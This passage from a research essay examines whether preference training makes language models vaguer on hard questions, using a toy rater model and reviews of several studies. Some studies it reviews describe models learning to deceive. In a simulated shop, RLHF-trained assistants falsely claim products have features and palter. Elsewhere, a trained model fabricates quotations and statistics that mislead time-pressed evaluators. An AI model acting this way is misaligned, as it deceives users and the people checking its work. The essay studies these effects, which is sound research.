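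However, training on the same labels can also override such differences. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) tested how a short prefix changed models' preferences between otherwise identical responses. The base models had different preferences, but these became much more alike after training on preference data. Neither study tested vagueness, so it is unknown how much the base model contributes to a reward model's preference for vague responses.

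Human raters probably did little to cause these reward models' preference for vague answers. People supplied about a tenth of the labels, and the labels as a whole did not favour vagueness. The more likely causes are the features that accompany vagueness, the base models, and AI-written labels that reward polished formatting. Better human labels would still help, particularly if they included comparisons in which a plain, specific answer beats a well-formatted, vague one, because the reward model would then have to learn the difference.

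## Whether trained models become vaguer on hard questions

Some reward models give vague answers higher scores than people would, so a chat model trained on those scores could become vague. We might expect this mostly on hard questions, because a specific answer to a hard question is often wrong, while a vague one almost never is. But a chat model that answers hard questions vaguely may not have learned this from preference pairs. People write less specifically about things they don't know well, and a model trained only on their writing could pick up the habit.

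### The claim as an interaction

The claim to test is therefore that specificity falls faster with difficulty after preference training than before it. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of difficulty depends on training. To test it, a researcher would ask a model the same questions before and after preference training, score how specific each response is, and fit

$$S = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 T + \beta_3 (D \times T)$$

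Here $S$ is specificity, $D$ is 0 for an easy question and 1 for a hard one, and $T$ is 0 before preference training and 1 after it. $\beta_1$ is the effect of difficulty before training, and $\beta_2$ is the effect of training on easy questions. $\beta_3$ is the extra effect of training on hard questions, so the claim is that $\beta_3$ is negative. These invented scores show three possible results:

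| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Drop | $\beta_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | |
| After: vaguer everywhere | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After: vaguer mainly on hard questions | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.18 |
| After: more specific on hard questions | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | +0.15 |

A researcher who tested only the finished model would see a drop in every case and couldn't tell which of these had happened.

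None of the studies below estimates $\beta_3$ for specificity under preference training, although several measure something close to it. They also study different kinds of difficulty. A question can be hard because the model doesn't know the answer or because the user won't like the answer, and preference training could affect responses differently in the two cases.

### A toy model of what raters reward

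A calculation with invented numbers shows why the result could go either way. Suppose a rater gives a vague answer 0.6 points and a specific answer 1 point, minus 2 if the rater catches an error in it. If $e$ is the chance that the specific answer is wrong and $d$ is the chance that the rater catches the error, the specific answer earns $1 - 2ed$ points on average.

| Question and rater | $e$ | $d$ | Specific answer | Vague answer |
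|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, careful rater | 0.05 | 0.8 | **0.92** | 0.60 |
| Hard, careful rater | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.30 | **0.60** |
| Hard, hurried rater | 0.5 | 0.1 | **0.90** | 0.60 |

On the hard question, where the specific answer is wrong half the time, the careful rater rewards the vague answer and the hurried rater rewards the specific one. The vague answer wins whenever $ed$, the chance that the specific answer is wrong and the rater catches the error, is above 0.2. A rater who catches fewer than one error in five therefore never rewards vagueness, however hard the question. If both kinds of rater label the data, confident guessing is rewarded on the hard question once more than half of them are hurried.

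Real raters can behave much like the hurried rater. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment with hidden instructions, raters caught at most about 9% of the assertive responses that contained factual errors.

The careful rater's preference for vagueness may be right. An error harms the tenant just as much if the rater misses it, so a specific answer is worth $1 - 2e$ to them, which is zero when $e$ is 0.5. A broad but useful answer such as "within a few weeks" could well be worth 0.6.

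The problem arises when the rater gives 0.6 points to an empty answer that is worth only 0.1 to the tenant. The specific answer is then better for the tenant as long as its chance of being wrong is below 45%, but the careful rater prefers the empty answer once that chance exceeds 29%. Between 29% and 45%, training would reward the empty answer even though the specific one is better for the tenant.

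The toy model also assumes that a chat model can predict which questions it is likely to get wrong. Otherwise the chat model could only learn to be vague on all questions or on none.

### Models that have had no preference training

Models seem to have some of this ability before any preference training. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, studied Pythia, a family of models trained only to predict text. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in", which names a real Australian cyclist, and the same sentences with invented names. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations could usually distinguish real names from invented ones. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, it ranked real names above invented ones over 90% of the time.

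The models mostly didn't use this information. They usually completed the sentence with a specific place even when the person didn't exist and "his hometown" would have been safe. The larger models also gave wrong specific endings a higher probability than correct general ones, although the smallest models did the opposite.

Difficulty therefore seems to have barely reduced specificity in these models, which puts $\beta_1$ close to zero. If preference training taught such a model to write "his hometown" for people it knows nothing about, $\beta_3$ would be negative and the model would be improved. Pythia dates from 2023, and completing a sentence differs from answering a user's question, so newer models may start from a different baseline.

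### A shop assistant trained for customer satisfaction

Liang and colleagues compared two small Llama models before and after RLHF in a simulated online shop. Each scenario offered three products, and the customer could see only the prices. The assistant also had a list of features. The researchers edited the list so that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it. The training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. An AI judge then classified what the assistant said about the feature. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

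| The feature list | Said the product had it, before | After | Noncommittal, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

We can estimate the interaction between training and difficulty from these figures by treating a missing entry as the hard case. Before training, noncommittal answers were 45 points more common when the entry was missing than when it was present (averaging the other two rows). After training, they were only 6 points more common. Under the claim, this gap should have grown, but it shrank by 39 points. Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way.

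The toy model predicts this for a rater who catches few errors, and a customer who can see only prices has almost no chance of catching a false claim about a television's panel. The assistant also seems to have kept its knowledge. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs separately with multiple-choice questions and concluded that training had changed its claims much more than its beliefs.

But the trained assistant's responses also contained more empty rhetoric (up 39.8%) and more weasel words (up 26.8%). These figures could be either percentage points or relative increases. More than 80% of the assistant's responses earned the top satisfaction rating.

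A response can sound more positive while saying less. The trained assistant, for example, said that two televisions "could potentially deliver" superior picture quality. A judge might well count this as a positive claim, although it gives the customer nothing to rely on. The experiment is good evidence that RLHF can replace honest uncertainty with false confidence. But Liang and colleagues report the rises in empty rhetoric and weasel words for all the scenarios together, so we can't tell whether they were larger in the hard cases, where the entry was missing.

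Liang and colleagues estimated how much each fault reduced the value of what people bought in the shop, controlling for the other faults. Empty rhetoric had no clear effect on that value before or after training, but the harm from paltering (misleading people with true statements) nearly doubled after training.

Outside the shop, empty rhetoric rose by about 9% and weasel words by about 10% in scenarios with 100 other assistant roles. On political questions, which are hard partly because people disagree about the answers, they rose by about 6% and 10%. Five widely used models also often used weasel words when asked for political opinions, ranging from 36% of responses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of that caution is reasonable, and we can't say how much of it came from preference training without earlier versions of these models to compare.

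The shop is an extreme case because it rewarded satisfaction before the customer could find out what they had bought. Ordinary preference data cover many tasks, and some of the raters check facts.

### Evaluators with three minutes to check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people who could check an answer but had little time to do so, unlike the shop's customers, who had no way to check.

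They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on Arena votes. For the programs, the reward was passing two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked code in a pilot study. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

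| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With the reward from Arena votes, their accuracy fell by 1.8 points. With the other reward for passages, evaluators judged wrongly 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing between the two possible answers.

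These results suggest that the detection rate $d$ in the toy model isn't fixed. On the passages, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35% with one reward and from 53% to 30% with the other. When a specific answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, the vague answer wins only if raters catch more than 40% of errors. By that rough measure, the vague answer would have won at the start of training and a confident guess would have won by the end. For programs, the share fell from 70% to 52%, which is still high enough for the vague answer to win.

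In one example, training made the argument for a wrong answer more specific. Both versions of a model chose the same wrong answer to a question about open-access journals. The earlier version argued in general terms that publishers might attract more authors and revenue. The trained version presented quotations attributed to named researchers and a claimed gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated evidence. An evaluator agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as the reason.

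The evaluators seem to have tried just as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, so the main problem was probably the imperfect reward.

The experiment couldn't show whether the models would become vaguer if allowed to, because the passage questions required a choice between two answers and the programming tasks required a program. Wen and colleagues also did not compare easy questions with hard ones, so their results support the toy model's prediction about hurried raters but don't test its prediction about careful ones.

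### Indirectness at each stage of training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* comes closer to comparing vagueness before and after preference training. It covers three small open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The stage before preference training is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses.

The study used ELEPHANT's measure of indirectness on two sets of prompts. One contains general requests for advice. The other contains posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, limited to cases where the community decided they had. These posts are socially hard because a direct answer tells users they were wrong. The table shows the share of indirect responses at each stage.

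| Model | Advice: base | Supervised | Preference | Posts: base | Supervised | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 20% | 87% | 87% | 4% | 73% | 69% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 35% | 89% | 88% | 8% | 66% | 84% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 31% | 90% | 94% | 7% | 67% | 83% |

People gave indirect responses to 19% of the advice questions and 4% of the posts.

Most of the indirectness had appeared by the end of supervised training. Many of the base models' responses were incoherent, which exaggerates the increase, but the increase is still large among coherent responses. The overall sycophancy scores show a similar pattern. On three benchmarks, the supervised versions already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained versions. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

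The posts are an exception. Preference training hardly changed indirectness on general advice, but raised it on the posts by 18 points for OLMo 3 and 16 for Tülu 3. This is the pattern the claim predicts if a question counts as hard when the true answer is unwelcome.

Part of this could be a ceiling effect, because about nine in ten advice responses were already indirect and that rate had little room to rise. Odds account for this better than percentage points. For OLMo 3, the odds of an indirect response rose 2.7-fold on the posts and fell slightly on general advice, so the interaction still looks strong. For Tülu 3, the odds rose 2.3-fold on the posts and 1.8-fold on general advice, a much smaller difference. SmolLM3 became slightly less indirect on the posts.

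The result for OLMo 3 suggests only that preference training can make a model less direct when telling users what they don't want to hear. Indirectness measures phrasing, not vagueness, so the model's responses could contain as much information as before.

It is also unclear whether human raters caused the change. *Don't Blame The Preferences* says preference training generally uses pairs annotated by people, but that doesn't establish who labelled the pairs for these three models. SmolLM3's preference pairs came from the Tülu 3 collection, yet the two models moved in opposite directions on the posts, so the labels alone can't explain the difference. The training method or the starting model probably mattered too.

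Human preferences could also have influenced the model earlier, through the supervised data. Other companies' models wrote much of that data, and those models had already been through preference training. A model that imitates their responses could learn to be indirect without being trained on any preference pairs.

Supervised examples can change more than tone. *Don't Blame The Preferences* cites a 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Neither effect is the same as vagueness, since a warm answer can give the tenant a precise but wrong deadline.

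### What finished models do when they are unsure

Trained models sometimes become vague when they are unsure. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, asked 14 models questions with answers of one to three words and told them to be as concise as possible. They counted any response longer than three tokens as verbose. One model replied "It is very large" when asked for the size of a dataset; the correct answer was 3,029.

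On average, verbose responses contained 12 points less of the correct answer than concise ones. The four models whose uncertainty the researchers measured were also more uncertain when their responses were longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't involve raters. When a model is uncertain, no informative first word stands out, so it may begin with a safe one, such as a word from the question. It then needs more words to finish the sentence.

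Vagueness was only one of five kinds of verbosity, however, along with repeating the question, listing several possible answers, adding details and adding formatting. The very specific answer "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds" counted as verbose for a question about the fastest 40-yard dash. The lower scores are also partly circular, because "It is very large" can't match the answer 3,029 no matter how sure the model is. The study gives some evidence that finished models are less informative on hard questions, but it didn't test versions of them from before preference training.

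More recent models often answer even when they lack the knowledge or information to do so correctly. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), five models answered 98.3% of the questions that contained all the necessary information. They were wrong on 57.4% of specialist questions, compared with 34.0% of general ones, and the gap was 21 to 25 percentage points for every model. When the researchers removed the name of a question's subject, only about a third of the responses contained a request for clarification.

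Vague answers are rarely false, so the higher error rate on specialist questions suggests that these models mostly kept giving specific answers, although a strict grader might also mark a vague answer wrong. The results fit the confident errors in the toy model better than its shift to vague answers. They can't show whether preference training caused this behavior, and other models may be more willing to admit that they don't know.

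### Training models to give less detail when unsure

Ellinger and Groh trained models to be less specific when they were unsure. They asked each model every question 20 times and looked for the most detailed answer that at least 16 responses supported. If a model gave several different birthdays for Einstein but consistently put them in 1879, the training answer was "1879". If the responses had too little in common, the training answer was "I don't know". The training was supervised and used no raters or preference pairs.

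The next table shows the average utility of the models' answers about birth and death dates, a score that gives partial credit for correct but broad answers and −1 for wrong ones. The last column shows the best result from shortening every answer to one fixed level, such as the year.

| Model | Before training | After training | Best fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
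| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

All four models improved on dates. Ministral and Qwen also did clearly better than any fixed level of detail, so they had learned something more useful than giving the year every time. On questions about places, the three smaller models improved and Gemma got slightly worse.

Ellinger and Groh also tested whether the models dropped detail mainly on harder questions. They compared answers before and after training on three other sets of questions, and measured difficulty by each model's confidence before training. For every model and every set, training was more likely to make an answer broader when that confidence was low. The odds of a broader answer were 11 times as high at low confidence as at high confidence for Qwen on one set, but only 1.3 times as high for LFM on another.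 The pattern mostly held after they controlled for the original answers' detail and length, but it was less certain on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions.

Here the effect of training depends on how difficult the question is, which is what the researchers wanted. When two people compared 200 pairs of answers, they found that training had made only 65 answers broader. It had made 17 more detailed and left 80 at the same level. The other 38 included refusals and answers that they couldn't compare.

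Before the training, Gemma often declined to answer. Afterward, its accuracy on types of question that were not in its training data rose from 25% to 36%, but it also gave wrong answers to many questions it had previously refused. Ellinger and Groh rank a refusal above a wrong answer, and under their ranking Gemma's original answer beat the new one in 1,103 comparisons. In 916 of those, the original was a refusal and the new answer was wrong. Ellinger and Groh suspect that requiring only 16 of 20 responses to agree may have encouraged these wrong answers, but they did not test a stricter rule.

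Agreement among a model's responses also doesn't guarantee that they are right. A model that has learned a false date may repeat it 20 times, and this method would then train it to keep giving that date.

### A direct test with existing models

Researchers could estimate $\beta_3$ for factual questions without training new models, because checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are available from just before and just after preference training. Ellinger and Groh's dataset has 3,178 birth and death dates of prominent people, and their formula can score how specific each answer is.

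The researchers would first ask the supervised version each question 20 times and measure the question's difficulty by the share of wrong answers. They would then collect a new answer from each version and compare how much each version's specificity drops from the easier half of the questions to the harder half. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3, around 1,600 questions in each half would give a better than 80% chance of detecting an extra drop of 0.05. For dates, a drop of that size means that the answer covers a period nearly twice as long.

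The 20 earlier responses would also show whether a drop was justified. If the supervised version gave the right year in 18 of them and the preference-trained version outputs "the nineteenth century", preference training has removed information the model could have given reliably. If they contained 12 different years, "the nineteenth century" is probably the better answer.

Questions about dates are easy to score, but they are unlike the tenant's request for advice. To test advice, the researchers would need an AI judge to compare what each response offers the user, and experts to decide which specific advice was correct. They should include both obscure questions and questions with unwelcome answers, because the forum posts suggest that preference training may affect the latter more.

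To find out whether human raters are responsible, the researchers would have to train models themselves. They could train two copies of the same supervised model on the same pairs of responses, one with labels from people and the other with labels from an AI judge. A third copy, trained on labels from people who had plenty of time to check the facts, would test the toy model's prediction that careful raters encourage vagueness and hurried ones encourage confident errors.
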